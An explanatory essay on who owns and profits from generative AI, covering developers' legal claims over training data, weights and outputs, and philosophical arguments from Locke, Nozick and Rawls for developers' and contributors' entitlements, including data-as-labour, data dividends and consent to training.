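# AI developers' claims over training data and outputs, and who deserves the benefits and control of AI

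## What developers claim, and the terms of the dispute

Generative AI models produce text, pictures and code on request. Developers train them by running enormous quantities of existing material, called training data, through a computer program and adjusting the program until it can produce similar material. Other people made most of that data. They are the model's contributors, whether or not they hold copyright in what they made. Several of the largest developers say they need no licence from contributors. The same companies sell access to their models on condition that customers do not use the outputs to train a rival. These two claims are part of a wider argument over three separate questions that people often treat as one: who owns advanced AI, who should profit from it, and who should decide what people do with it.

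OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes claims over both training data and outputs. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that its models "learn from the works and extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights", and that US copyright law therefore permits the training. Lehane calls this the "freedom to learn". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit individual users from extracting output automatically or using it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because the first concerns copyright, which binds everybody, while the second concerns terms that customers accept when they open an account. A novelist whose book is in the training data has no such agreement with OpenAI. But both positions concern whether one party may build a model from text that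 another party produced. Hartley, in *To Whom Does the World Belong?*, calls the two halves of this question the input problem and the output problem.

### How developers make a model, and what there is to own

To collect training data, developers scrape websites with automated tools or start from an archive such as Common Crawl, a free collection of more than 250 billion web pages, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). They add Wikipedia's backup files, material licensed from publishers, data from their own users and, in some cases, the contents of "shadow libraries", which hold pirated copies of whole books. Developers often call their sources "publicly available", which can mean only that the material is on the internet, with or without anyone's permission.

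At this stage, the works themselves are what can be owned. Copyright gives an author, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control over certain uses of an original work. In the United States, these uses are copying, distributing, adapting, and publicly performing or displaying the work. Copyright covers the way a work expresses something, but anyone may use its facts and ideas. Many contributors hold no copyright in what they contributed. For example, a newspaper usually owns what its staff write, and the copyright in old books has expired.

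Next the developer copies and sorts the data, which includes moving files between storage systems, converting formats, discarding junk and removing "next" buttons and counts of likes. The Pile, a dataset that several developers have used for language models, combines 22 collections, including one of nearly five million biomedical articles and Books3, which holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. It draws on some collections more heavily than others, so it contains duplicates. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that this stage clearly involves the right to make copies, and that deleting the files afterwards does not change the analysis. A developer without a licence or a legal defence may therefore have infringed copyright before training starts. The compiled dataset is also something to own, separate from the books and articles in it. Although the developer did not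 write the books, it chose, cleaned and weighted the mixture, and those choices can be valuable in themselves.

The developer then trains the model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The Copyright Office illustrates the method with a simple function that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. A program compares the predictions with past sales, averages the squared errors, and changes the two numbers to reduce that average, perhaps arriving at sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. A language model has billions of weights, which start out random, and is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the training data includes the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The program checks the probability the model gave to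 "people" after "There are few", then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. It does the same for every later token in the passage, and for every passage in the dataset.

It is harder to say who owns the resulting weights. The developer designed the training process and paid for the computers, while the contributors' writing determined the weights' values. The weights are too small to contain a copy of all the training data. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Copyright Office that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the images used to train it take up about 80,000. But models do memorise some of their training data. Researchers found that one language model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a dataset of over 200 million documents. The Office believes that copying weights infringes a work's copyright only if the weights retain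 substantial protected expression from that work. If that is right, most contributors have no copyright interest in the weights, though they may have a moral claim.

After this first phase, developers usually train the model further on smaller, carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions or gives answers that people prefer. Other companies can also do this if they can get the weights, as Perplexity and Nvidia did with Meta's Llama 3. OpenAI may also train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rules out training on what business customers send and receive in its *Commercial Terms of Service*. A single set of weights may therefore result from the work of two or three companies and contributions from many of their customers.

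Finally, the model answers requests, and its replies are called its output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Meta, Microsoft and Google have released some models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that does this gives up most of its practical control and can rely only on its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, does not grant permission to companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users.

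### Four claims and the law behind each

Developers claim freedom to use novels, articles and photographs as training data, secrecy for the compiled dataset, ownership of the weights, and a right to limit what others do with the output. They seldom claim to own the works themselves. Each claim has a different legal basis, so a developer can be right about one and wrong about another.

In the United States the freedom to use works rests on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. A court decides case by case, weighing four factors:

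- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that the copying serves a new purpose or gives the material a different character
- the nature of the original work, since copyright protects a poem more strongly than a table of facts
- how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was
- market harm, the effect of the copying on the market for the original or for licences to use it

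Lehane relies mainly on the first and fourth factors, arguing that training produces something "wholly new and different" and does not erode the commercial value of the originals. He adds that Chinese developers will train on everything regardless, so a licensing rule would give them the lead. That argument concerns what the law ought to be and does not fit easily under any of the four factors. Fair use also does not settle the matter abroad. The European Union allows text and data mining under exceptions from which rights holders can opt out, an arrangement Lehane criticises in his letter as unpredictable for developers.

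Developers rely on trade secret law to protect their datasets. A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep hidden. Protection ends once the information becomes public, and it does not stop a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

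In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. By July the dispute was before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in favour of more openness, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

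Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. Both summaries are quite general, so they are decent evidence that a developer can publish something without giving away its training recipe. They are much weaker evidence of how a detailed list would affect a developer. Secrecy also harms contributors, because an author who cannot see what is in a dataset will struggle to find out whether it includes a particular book.

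Developers argue least for their ownership of the weights, perhaps because few people have challenged it directly. OpenAI simply states that it and its affiliates own all rights in their services. Copyright looks like a weak basis for owning weights, since an automatic procedure sets them and US law requires a human author. Secrecy and physical possession probably protect developers' control more than copyright does. The Copyright Office notes that developers are more likely to treat weights as proprietary than they are the code that defines a model's structure. Meta, for example, lets anyone read Llama's code but makes people accept a licence before they download the weights. Lehane's letter lists the theft of weights among the kinds of intellectual property theft the US government should guard against.

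Developers limit the use of outputs by contract, through terms that customers accept in exchange for access to the model. Copyright would not help developers much. OpenAI assigns to the user all its rights in the output, "if any", because a text that a model wrote from a bare prompt may have no copyright owner. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably holds no copyright in its models' output and would do better to rely on its terms of service against companies that practise distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. But a contract binds only the customer who agreed to it, not a stranger who later finds the same output on a public website.

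Anthropic tells customers that they own their outputs but may not use them to train a competing model. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives two reasons for the ban. The first is safety, since a model that someone else trains on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot monitor how people use it. The second is commercial, since customers should not use Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The ban's exceptions fit the commercial reason better than the safety one. Customers may train tools that sort documents or detect the mood of a review, which do not compete with chatbots, although Anthropic could not monitor the use of those tools either. However, a tool that sorts documents is also much less dangerous than a general-purpose model.

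### Benefit rights and control rights

A customer who owns an AI's answer but may not use it to train a competing model has most of what people mean by ownership. In law, ownership is a bundle of rights, and different people can hold different parts of it. For AI, the most important division is between benefit rights (to a share of the gains) and control rights (to take part in decisions). For example, someone who holds non-voting shares in a drug company collects dividends but has no say in what the company makes. The regulator that licenses the company's drugs can keep one off the market but receives none of the profit.

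Copyright normally joins benefit and control, because an owner who can refuse permission can also charge for it, but the law can separate them. Under a compulsory licence, for example, anyone may use a work for a set fee, so the author is paid but can't refuse. An author who can opt out of training but gets nothing for staying in has a little control and no benefit. A government could likewise tax AI companies heavily and leave every decision to their boards, or forbid a dangerous model without owning shares in the firm that built it. Someone who says that the public should "own" AI might want the public to have the benefits, the control, or both.

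### Four descriptions of training

People can agree on every technical step and still describe training in four different ways, each of which favours a different claimant. Some call it learning, comparing the model to a student in a library who owes the authors nothing for what the reading makes possible, which favours the developers. Others call it taking, or "mass appropriation" in Hartley's phrase, because developers used other people's labour without asking, which favours the contributors. A third description is inheriting, in which the model draws on language, science and culture that many generations built up and no living person made alone, and the heir is the public as a whole. The fourth concerns the consequences of building the model rather than the sources of its data. It describes training as exposing others to risk, including people who neither wrote any of the text nor hold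 any shares, and it favours everyone who would be harmed if the system went wrong.

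## The case that those who build AI are entitled to what it earns

Describing training as learning helps developers answer the charge that they took something, but it does not explain why the earnings should be theirs. Defenders give three reasons, often without distinguishing them: the developers did the work, they broke no rule in getting what they have, and nobody would fund the next model if the returns went to someone else.

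Deserving something is different from being entitled to it. Babcock, in *Nozick, Distributive Justice, and Difference Between Entitlement and Desert*, traces the distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People deserve something when a quality they have, or something they did, makes it fitting for them to get it. They are entitled to it when they have met a condition that gives them a right to it. A restaurant with good food and hard-working staff may deserve your business tonight, but it has no right to it. A lottery winner is entitled to the prize without having done anything to deserve it.

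### Labour

The argument from labour goes back to the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumes that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but argues that one person can come to own a piece of it without asking everyone else. He reasons that we each own our own person, and therefore our own labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak joins labour to them and owns them from that moment, since anyone who had to wait for all mankind's consent would starve. Locke attaches two conditions. Nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils, and there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who drinks from a river satisfies the second condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, because he leaves a whole river for everybody else.

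Locke's argument fits AI quite well at first. Anyone with a scraper could copy open web pages, and Common Crawl gave its archive away. Locke thought that labour accounted for nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and possibly ninety-nine hundredths, and a developer might say the same of its work on a raw crawl full of menus and duplicate pages. Developers meet the proviso more easily than the acorn gatherer does, because copying a web page leaves it in place for others. Locke also has an answer for people who resent such ownership. He says that a farmer who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. A company that offers a free chatbot could similarly claim to have given back more than it took.

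Locke's argument, however, is about things in the state nature left them in, such as acorns, and the articles in training data are products of human work. He says that anyone who covets land somebody else has already improved wants "the benefit of another's Pains, which he had no right to". He also counts the people who broke the oxen and dug the iron, as well as the ploughman and the baker, among those whose labour goes into a loaf of bread. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote the training data are among those whose labour goes into AI. This does not automatically entitle them to a share of what it earns, because a smith who has sold a plough has no further claim on the bread, but many of them never sold anything to a developer.

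Wikipedia is closer to another of Locke's cases, the English common, which the law kept open to a parish. Nobody could enclose part of a common without the other commoners' consent, but any of them could graze a horse there and own the grass it ate. Training on Wikipedia is like grazing, because the encyclopedia stays open to everyone. But commons had rules about grazing, much as Wikipedia's licence has rules about crediting its authors.

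Although Nozick (1974) is one of the best-known defenders of private property, he raises a deeper problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks why people who mix their labour with a thing should gain the thing rather than lose the labour. If he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea and it spread evenly through the water, he asks, would he own the sea or would he have wasted his juice?

Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely loses the juice. Developers put a great deal of work into a model, but they claim only the weights, which would not exist without that work, and not the data used to train it. They may well own the weights, but if they made them from other people's material, their work alone does not settle the question. Nozick's question is just as awkward for contributors. A blogger whose thousand posts went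 into a dataset of billions of pages has also mixed something she owned with something vast, and perhaps she has lost her claim to what she contributed.

Nozick considers revising the argument so that people own a thing because their labour made it more valuable. He then asks why they should own the whole thing rather than just the added value, and says that nobody has devised a workable scheme for owning added value. Applied to AI, the revised argument would give developers the value their engineering added, but it wouldn't settle who should get the rest of the earnings. Developers' labour is therefore a much better argument for giving them a substantial share of what a model earns than for giving them all of it.

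### Learning from what nobody owns

Developers would avoid most of these difficulties if what they took from books and web pages had never belonged to anyone, which is why the comparison with a student matters so much to them. Complete Music Update's *Trump must weigh in on AI copyright debate* quotes another line from Lehane's letter to the White House, that OpenAI's models "are trained to not replicate works for consumption by the public". Lehane also asked the government to preserve the models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material", according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, and Google made a similar request that week. In 2026 Anthropic made a related argument in a case that Universal Music and other publishers had brought over song lyrics. It said in a filing quoted by the news site PYMNTS that the lyrics served to "help Claude understand human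 language".

The principle behind these statements is sound. A novelist who learned pacing from Agatha Christie owes her estate nothing, and doctors do not pay textbook authors a royalty for each patient. If a model learns only general patterns like these, such as the order of English adjectives or the fact that detective stories end with an explanation, then its developer, like someone gathering acorns, has taken only what anyone is free to take.

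However, the comparison covers only what a learner takes away from a book, not how the learner got it. A student who learns chemistry from a stolen textbook is still guilty of theft. The comparison also does not cover passages that models memorise, since a memorised passage is not a pattern. Scale matters too. One of the judges who ruled on training in 2025 observed that a model lets people produce competing works in a "miniscule fraction of the time and creativity" they would otherwise need, although Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense* notes that he still considered the training transformative. People have let each other learn freely where learners read and write slowly and often go on to teach others, so the human case does not prove that the same custom is right for machines, although it may be.

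A student keeps what she later earns because she did the learning, but in AI training the model does the learning, and the company is more like someone who owns the student. Labour arguments might then favour the AI system itself, which does the work that customers pay for. Some advocates of AI rights accept something close to this for future systems. They argue that an AI with the agency and intelligence of a human adult should be able to own property, make contracts and choose its employer, and that refusing because it is not biological would be arbitrary. They add that an AI that can earn and trade has less reason to take things by force. Critics reply that moral standing depends on the capacity to feel, and that intelligence does not establish this capacity. They also argue that AI workers would earn next to nothing, because anyone could run more copies until wages fell to the cost of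 running them. Locke would probably have sided with the company, since he counts both the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut as his own. That answer is reasonable if a model is like the horse, but if it is more like the servant, someone has to explain what it agreed to.

### Entitlement without desert

Under Nozick's own theory, developers can be entitled to what they earn without deserving it. People are entitled to a holding if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it through a just transfer, such as a sale or a gift, from someone who was entitled to it. The theory also requires violations of these rules to be corrected. It does not require holdings to follow a pattern, such as equality or reward according to merit. Suppose a government gave every citizen one share in an AI company on Monday. By Friday some people would have sold their shares,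 given them to their children or lost them in a bet, so holdings would be unequal although nobody had done anything wrong. To keep them equal, the government would have to stop people from doing what they like with their own shares.

An AI developer can describe its own history in these terms. Investors put in their own money, engineers sold their labour for salaries and stock, chipmakers sold chips, and customers pay every month because they would rather have the model than the money. If every step was fair, the profits belong to the company, however lucky or unpleasant its founders may be. The argument doesn't depend on what anyone deserves, so the usual objection that no AI executive is ten thousand times more deserving than a nurse is correct but doesn't refute it.

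On Nozick's theory, though, developers are entitled to what they earn only if every step that led to it was just, and the doubtful step is how they obtained their training data. A developer that bought a licence can point to a just transfer. Others have to show that the material was free to take. A developer that copied books from a pirate library may have neither defence. This is a more serious problem under Nozick's theory than under many egalitarian theories, because later honest sales do not make up for an unjust acquisition.

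Even where nobody owned the material, Nozick requires a version of the proviso, though a weaker one than a strict reading of Locke's. The taking must not make things worse for people who were free to use the thing before and now are not. He expressly excludes the harm someone causes by taking materials, making what another person sells and competing for the same customers. So an illustrator who loses commissions to an image model has no complaint under his proviso, as long as she can still look at and learn from all the pictures she could before. She might have a stronger case under Locke's "enough, and as good" if it covered the chance to earn a living, but he applies the phrase to land and water, never to customers.

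But Nozick's competitor works with materials that nobody owned, whereas developers may have made the model that competes with the illustrator partly from her own pictures. Copyright owners stress this point in the current US lawsuits. Whitford (2026), in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*, reports that they accept that ChatGPT has many novel uses but argue that it can still substitute for the works it was trained on. Nozick's exception for competition applies in full if the developer took only patterns that nobody owned, and the illustrator is then in the position of a baker whose apprentice has opened a better bakery. If the developer took something that belonged to her, it needed her permission, and the exception does not apply. Nobody can use the proviso to settle the dispute until they have established what the developer took.

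It is also unclear what to compare the illustrator's position with, since Nozick admits that he has not fixed the baseline. Compared with a world without image models, she has lost commissions and gained a cheap tool, and she may gain much more if AI improves medicine. The French socialist Charles Fourier argued similarly that civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to hunt and graze animals. Nozick replies that it would owe compensation only to those who had lost more than they gained. With AI that could still be a fair number of people, because everyone may gain a little while a few trades bear the losses.

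Nozick's closest example to an advanced AI model is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher does not violate the proviso, because anyone else can get the same chemicals. The owner of the only water hole in a desert does violate it if he charges whatever he likes. AI developers resemble the researcher as long as newcomers can get chips, electricity and data. If a few companies bought exclusive rights to most of the good data, they would look more like the owner of the water hole. Nozick would also limit patents to roughly the time someone else would have needed to invent the same thing. Several companies built similar chatbots within a year or two of each other, so on his view an exclusive right to the basic idea should have been short.

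Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016), an essay on an academic blog, objects more generally that Nozick treats property rights created by existing states as absolute while dismissing the conditions, such as taxes, that come with them. This objection is debatable for acorns, which one can imagine owning without a government, but it is much stronger against AI companies. Legislatures and courts created the present forms of trade secrets, limited companies and enforceable terms of service, and the same legislatures tax profits. A company can argue that a particular tax is foolish more easily than it can argue that the state could create these rights but not attach any terms to them.

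### Luck

John Rawls offers the best-known alternative to Nozick's theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) argues that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. He therefore proposes to treat the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset. Under his difference principle, talented people may gain from their good luck only on terms that also improve the position of those who are worst off.

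This view applies easily to AI researchers, since they were good at mathematics when the web and the chips already existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a similar point in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). He tells students that they are far more capable than their great-great-grandparents mainly because of what society has built up since, which he calls scaffolding.

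Rawls accepts that people are entitled to their pay. People who do what the rules reward have a legitimate expectation of that reward, and society must honour it. But he thinks such entitlements depend on the rules, so we cannot use them to decide what the rules should be. Courts and legislatures are still deciding many of the rules on training data, so AI developers cannot yet appeal to settled expectations about them.

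Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". A painter can earn the right to her painting without having first earned her eye for colour. He also argues that people are entitled to their talents whether or not they deserve them, and so are entitled to whatever comes from those talents through fair steps. He thinks Rawls's principle would suit goods that fell from the sky like manna, because nobody would have a special claim to them. But real goods are made by particular people, and if society has to offer some of them a larger share to get a larger output, Nozick thinks this suggests that they contribute more and have a claim to more.

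Nozick is right that luck alone does not cancel a claim. Otherwise the contributors would lose their claims too, since novelists are as lucky in their gifts as programmers. But his reply covers only what people gain from their talents by fair steps, so it still matters whether developers obtained the training data fairly. He also says in passing that he is not talking about an "inextricably entangled joint product", and a trained model is highly entangled. A company can judge roughly what an engineer contributes from what rivals would pay her. There is no comparable market test of what one novel added to a model when the developer used it without paying.

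### Incentives

The argument from incentives is that, regardless of what anyone deserves, investors who expect to lose their returns will not fund the next model, and everyone will be worse off. OpenAI's history is decent evidence for this. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Altman told the Stanford eCorner audience that its founders had not realised how much money they would need for computing. When the host mentioned that the company had burned $520 million in the previous year, Altman said he did not care whether it was $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion, as long as OpenAI could pay its bills and eventually create much more value than that. It is hard to imagine donors supplying such sums.

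The need for incentives justifies some reward, but it does not determine how much. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and has a one in five chance of succeeding. Investors would break even on average if a success returned $50 billion, but they would want more for the risk and the wait, say $80 billion. If the model then earns $300 billion, the need for incentives gives no reason to leave them the other $220 billion. In practice nobody knows the odds, and the hope of an enormous payout may be what draws money to long shots, so a government that capped returns at $80 billion could easily get the figure wrong. A tax that investors know about in advance also does much less damage than one imposed after the success. These are reasons to be cautious in setting the amount, but they do not give investors a right to the whole $300 billion.

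The people who run a company may need less money from it than those who fund it. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, Altman, who owned no equity in OpenAI in 2023, explained that he already had enough money and wanted an interesting life and some impact.

Incentives matter to authors as well as AI developers. OpenAI told the White House that the United States attracts so much AI investment "largely because the fair use doctrine promotes AI development", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI calls for US government to codify 'fair use' for AI training*. But copyright exists to encourage people to write, and the US Constitution allows exclusive rights in order to promote progress. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, argues that both technological innovation and creative work serve the public and that judges should weigh both. If free training data brings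 in more investment but leaves fewer people able to live by writing, we can't determine from the incentive argument alone whether losing the investment or losing the writers would be worse.

It also gives developers no control. Under Nozick's theory, a full owner both controls a thing and profits from it, but investors need only a return, as buyers of non-voting shares show. Nozick does mention one practical advantage of private control, that someone with a new idea can try it without first convincing a single person or small group. That is a good reason to have many independent developers making ordinary business decisions, but a poor reason to let three or four companies decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

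### What developers concede

Developers do not always claim that the gains are theirs alone. Stanford eCorner describes OpenAI's original mission as building general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity", and the company's charter makes a similar commitment. Altman went further in 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East, when he told a conference in San Francisco that the technology's benefits, access and governance belong "to humanity as a whole", and that people "should not trust one company and certainly not one person".

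Statements like this have not always meant the same thing. In 2024 Altman said that governments and democratic processes have "the loudest voice" in deciding how to constrain AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* takes its title from a statement he made in 2026, but it also describes him as opposed to government regulation, so he may have meant that individuals should make their own choices. OpenAI's (2025) summary of its proposals to the White House refers to the "freedom to access and benefit from AI", which a paying subscriber arguably already has.

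The effect on the entitlement argument depends on whether OpenAI is promising a gift or acknowledging a debt. Owners can give away what they had a right to keep, but people don't normally say that a gift belongs to the recipient before it is given. If the benefits and governance of AI do belong to humanity, OpenAI is more like a trustee, who may take reasonable payment for the work but must hold the rest for someone else. The incentive argument would still apply, since a trustee also has to attract capital, but OpenAI could no longer claim everything left over. Developers' later offers of equity to the public fit either reading.

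Nozick's theory also gives weight to agreements. Donors who gave money to a nonprofit because of its mission have some claim to have it keep to that mission, and on his view their claim does not depend on whether the public deserves anything. A remark at a conference is a much weaker basis for a claim, since it transfers no property and does not commit Anthropic or Google, whose chief executives did not make it.

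## The case that people whose work was used are owed consent and payment

Many people whose work was used to train AI models say developers obtained it unfairly. They have three complaints, which people often treat as one: developers used their work without asking, did not pay for it, and built models that now compete with them for customers.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy. Suppose a developer trains an image model on the portfolio of a children's book illustrator. If she objects that nobody asked her, she wants a veto, the right to keep her pictures out of the model whatever the developer offers. If she would have agreed for money, she wants a fee. If publishers now generate pictures instead of hiring her, she wants compensation for lost income. A fee for 500 pictures might come to $500, while she might have lost $30,000 a year in commissions. A veto wouldn't bring the commissions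 back either, because the model would be about as good without her pictures.

Competition is the hardest of these complaints to connect to the use of anyone's work. An illustrator who never put a picture online may lose just as many commissions, so a scheme to compensate people for lost work would have to pay some whose work developers never used. Precel, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, treat the loss of control over existing work and the loss of future work as separate harms for a similar reason. But they also note that the professions that supplied much of the training data may be the most exposed to competition from the models. The burden may also be uneven in other ways. They estimate that common training datasets over-represent writing by Jewish Americans by a factor of about 2 to 6.5, although they know of no evidence that any developer intended this.

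Some contributors mainly want credit. Monica Boța-Moisin coined the slogan "consent, credit and compensation" in 2017 for protecting Indigenous peoples' cultural property, according to Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. They interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers and concluded that the slogan is harder to apply than it sounds. They also cite research in which creative workers gave up some pay to have their names on their work. Most countries protect an author's right to be named, but US law has no general right of this kind.

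### Data as labour

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who popularised virtual reality, made an early case for payment in his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). He compares Kodak, which once employed more than 140,000 people, with Instagram, which employed thirteen when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. In an extract published by Gizmodo as *Jaron Lanier wants you to get money for your Instagram photos*, he argues that Instagram was worth so much because millions of users contributed to it without being paid. He wants digital networks to track who supplied what and pay them for it. Nieman Lab's *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013) quotes him as saying this would be a freelance economy in which people earn "not just income but also wealth".

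The comparison with Kodak is weaker than it looks. Kodak made film, which nobody with a digital camera needs, so many of its jobs would have disappeared even if Instagram had paid every user. The payments would also have been small. If 30 million users had shared the whole billion dollars, each would have received a single payment of about $33. Lanier has a stronger argument when he says that the users created much of the value but the owners received nearly all the money.

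*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier co-wrote, turned this into an economic argument. Technology companies treat the data people generate as a by-product that belongs to whoever collects it, but the paper proposes treating it at least partly as the product of work. In a summary of the paper, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl explain that a handful of companies buy most of the data, usually by offering a free service in exchange. Buyers with few rivals can hold the price down, but they then get less data, and of lower quality, than they would in a competitive market. Lanier and Weyl draw their remedies from the history of labour: more competition among buyers, unions that could call data strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data, and perhaps a minimum wage for data.

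They were writing about people who tag friends in photographs or ask Alexa to skip a song. Few of those people would say they were working, while a novelist plainly was. But both are in the same bargaining position, which is why the comparison with labour is useful. A company loses almost nothing when one user leaves or one novelist refuses, just as a large factory loses almost nothing when one worker quits. Unions exist because of that imbalance, however hard or easy the work is.

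Labour is nevertheless an awkward basis for a share of AI profits, because some of the workers have already been paid. Newspapers, for example, paid their reporters for the articles in the training data. Work also isn't the only basis for a claim. Researchers used the cells of Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman, in many medical innovations without her knowledge. Precel and colleagues recount that her descendants accused a biotechnology company of unjustly enriching itself and reached a settlement with it. Lacks had done no work for the company. Her family argued that it had profited from something of hers without permission, which is closer to what most authors say about AI.

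### Data dividends

A wage for new data would not pay people whose data developers have already used. Advocates of data dividends therefore propose giving contributors a share of the profits, including for past contributions. In 2019 the governor of California announced his interest in a data dividend. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, noticed that most advocates assumed the dividend would be meritocratic, so that people whose data improved a system more would receive more. They simulated how this would work with ten datasets and took no position on whether anyone should pay dividends.

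For each piece of data, they estimated how much worse the system would have been without it, then tried several formulas for turning the estimates into money. One formula gave nearly everyone the same amount. Others produced dividends far more unequal than US incomes. On the Gini index (0 means everyone receives the same, 100 means one person receives everything), US incomes score 39 and some of the dividends scored about 80. When one formula was applied to a dataset about people's incomes, the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. Paying a flat rate for each product review was also very unequal, because a few people write a great many reviews.

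In one of their examples, someone who writes a 7 with a bar across it may make a program worse at telling 7s from 1s. For the same handwriting, that person would earn nothing under a formula that rewards only improvements, but would be paid well under one that rewards any large effect, on the grounds that developers learn from such failures. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) adds that data from people who spend more may be worth more to companies, in which case paying for data by its value would send more money to the better off.

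The simulations used small systems that sorted things into categories, not chatbots, so the exact figures may not carry over. Measuring merit could well be harder for chatbots, since the estimates were very accurate for the simplest systems but poor for neural networks, which include language models.

How much this matters depends on what the dividend is for. Paying by measured merit is a bad way to reduce inequality. If the dividend is meant to give contributors what they deserve, inequality is not in itself an objection, since book royalties are very unequal too. But the effect of someone's data on a model is a strange measure of what they deserve, because it depends on what everyone else happened to supply. An equal payment to each person avoids this problem but has little to do with who contributed what.

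### What people could have agreed to

No payment answers the complaint about consent, because a person who would have refused has still lost the chance to refuse. It is less clear what valid consent would have looked like. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, start from medicine, where a patient must be capable of deciding, understand what is proposed and choose freely. The patient agrees to a particular operation with known risks. They argue that consent to AI training falls short in three ways:

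- People cannot foresee what a model will produce from their data. An actor who records her voice for audiobooks may find that the model can also use it to endorse a politician.
- They cannot really take their consent back, because their data has already influenced the weights.
- By agreeing, they may reduce their own later freedom, as when people hand over financial records that a lender's algorithm then uses to turn them down.

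The problem is worse for people who published before anyone had thought of the use. Someone who answered a plumbing question on a forum in 2009 could agree to let strangers read the answer and search engines list it, but could not have specifically agreed to let a company use it to build a chatbot that answers plumbing questions for a monthly fee, because no such product existed.

But she may have accepted terms that let the forum do whatever it liked with her posts. Pistilli and Trevelin think such agreements offer only an illusion of choice, but they go too far if they mean that nobody can consent to a use they did not foresee. Programmers often release code for anyone to use for any purpose, and a painter who sells a canvas outright can't object to where the buyer hangs it. People can consent to open-ended terms as long as they know the terms are open-ended and could have refused them.

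Terms of service are weakest on that second condition. They are long, companies change them often, and users cannot negotiate them. In 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making people accept extensive tracking, including on other companies' websites, as a condition of using the network. Facebook appealed. The authority's reasoning is persuasive for a network that all your friends use, but much less so for a plumbing forum with a dozen rivals. Some contributors, such as a blogger whose own website a developer scraped, never accepted any terms.

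Pistilli and Trevelin mention a more workable account of consent from the researcher Catherine Flick, who treats it as giving up an expectation that others would normally have to respect. On this account, the voice actor can consent without imagining every sentence the model might speak, as long as she knowingly gives up what a person recording audiobooks would ordinarily expect. She has a strong complaint about the political endorsement. The plumber has a weaker complaint, but not a negligible one, because forum members generally expected to help other people rather than to supply a product.

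A veto is also much more effective before training than after it. To remove one person's influence from a trained model completely, a developer would normally have to retrain it without that person's work. Researchers have developed methods that split the training data into portions, so that only the part of the model trained on the affected portion needs retraining, but these methods are difficult to use at scale.

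Many developers offer an opt-out instead, which treats silence as agreement. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, list its practical failings. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. The website's owner controls the file, so a writer may have no say in it, and the file does not cover copies of her work elsewhere. Some crawlers ignore it. Researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text.

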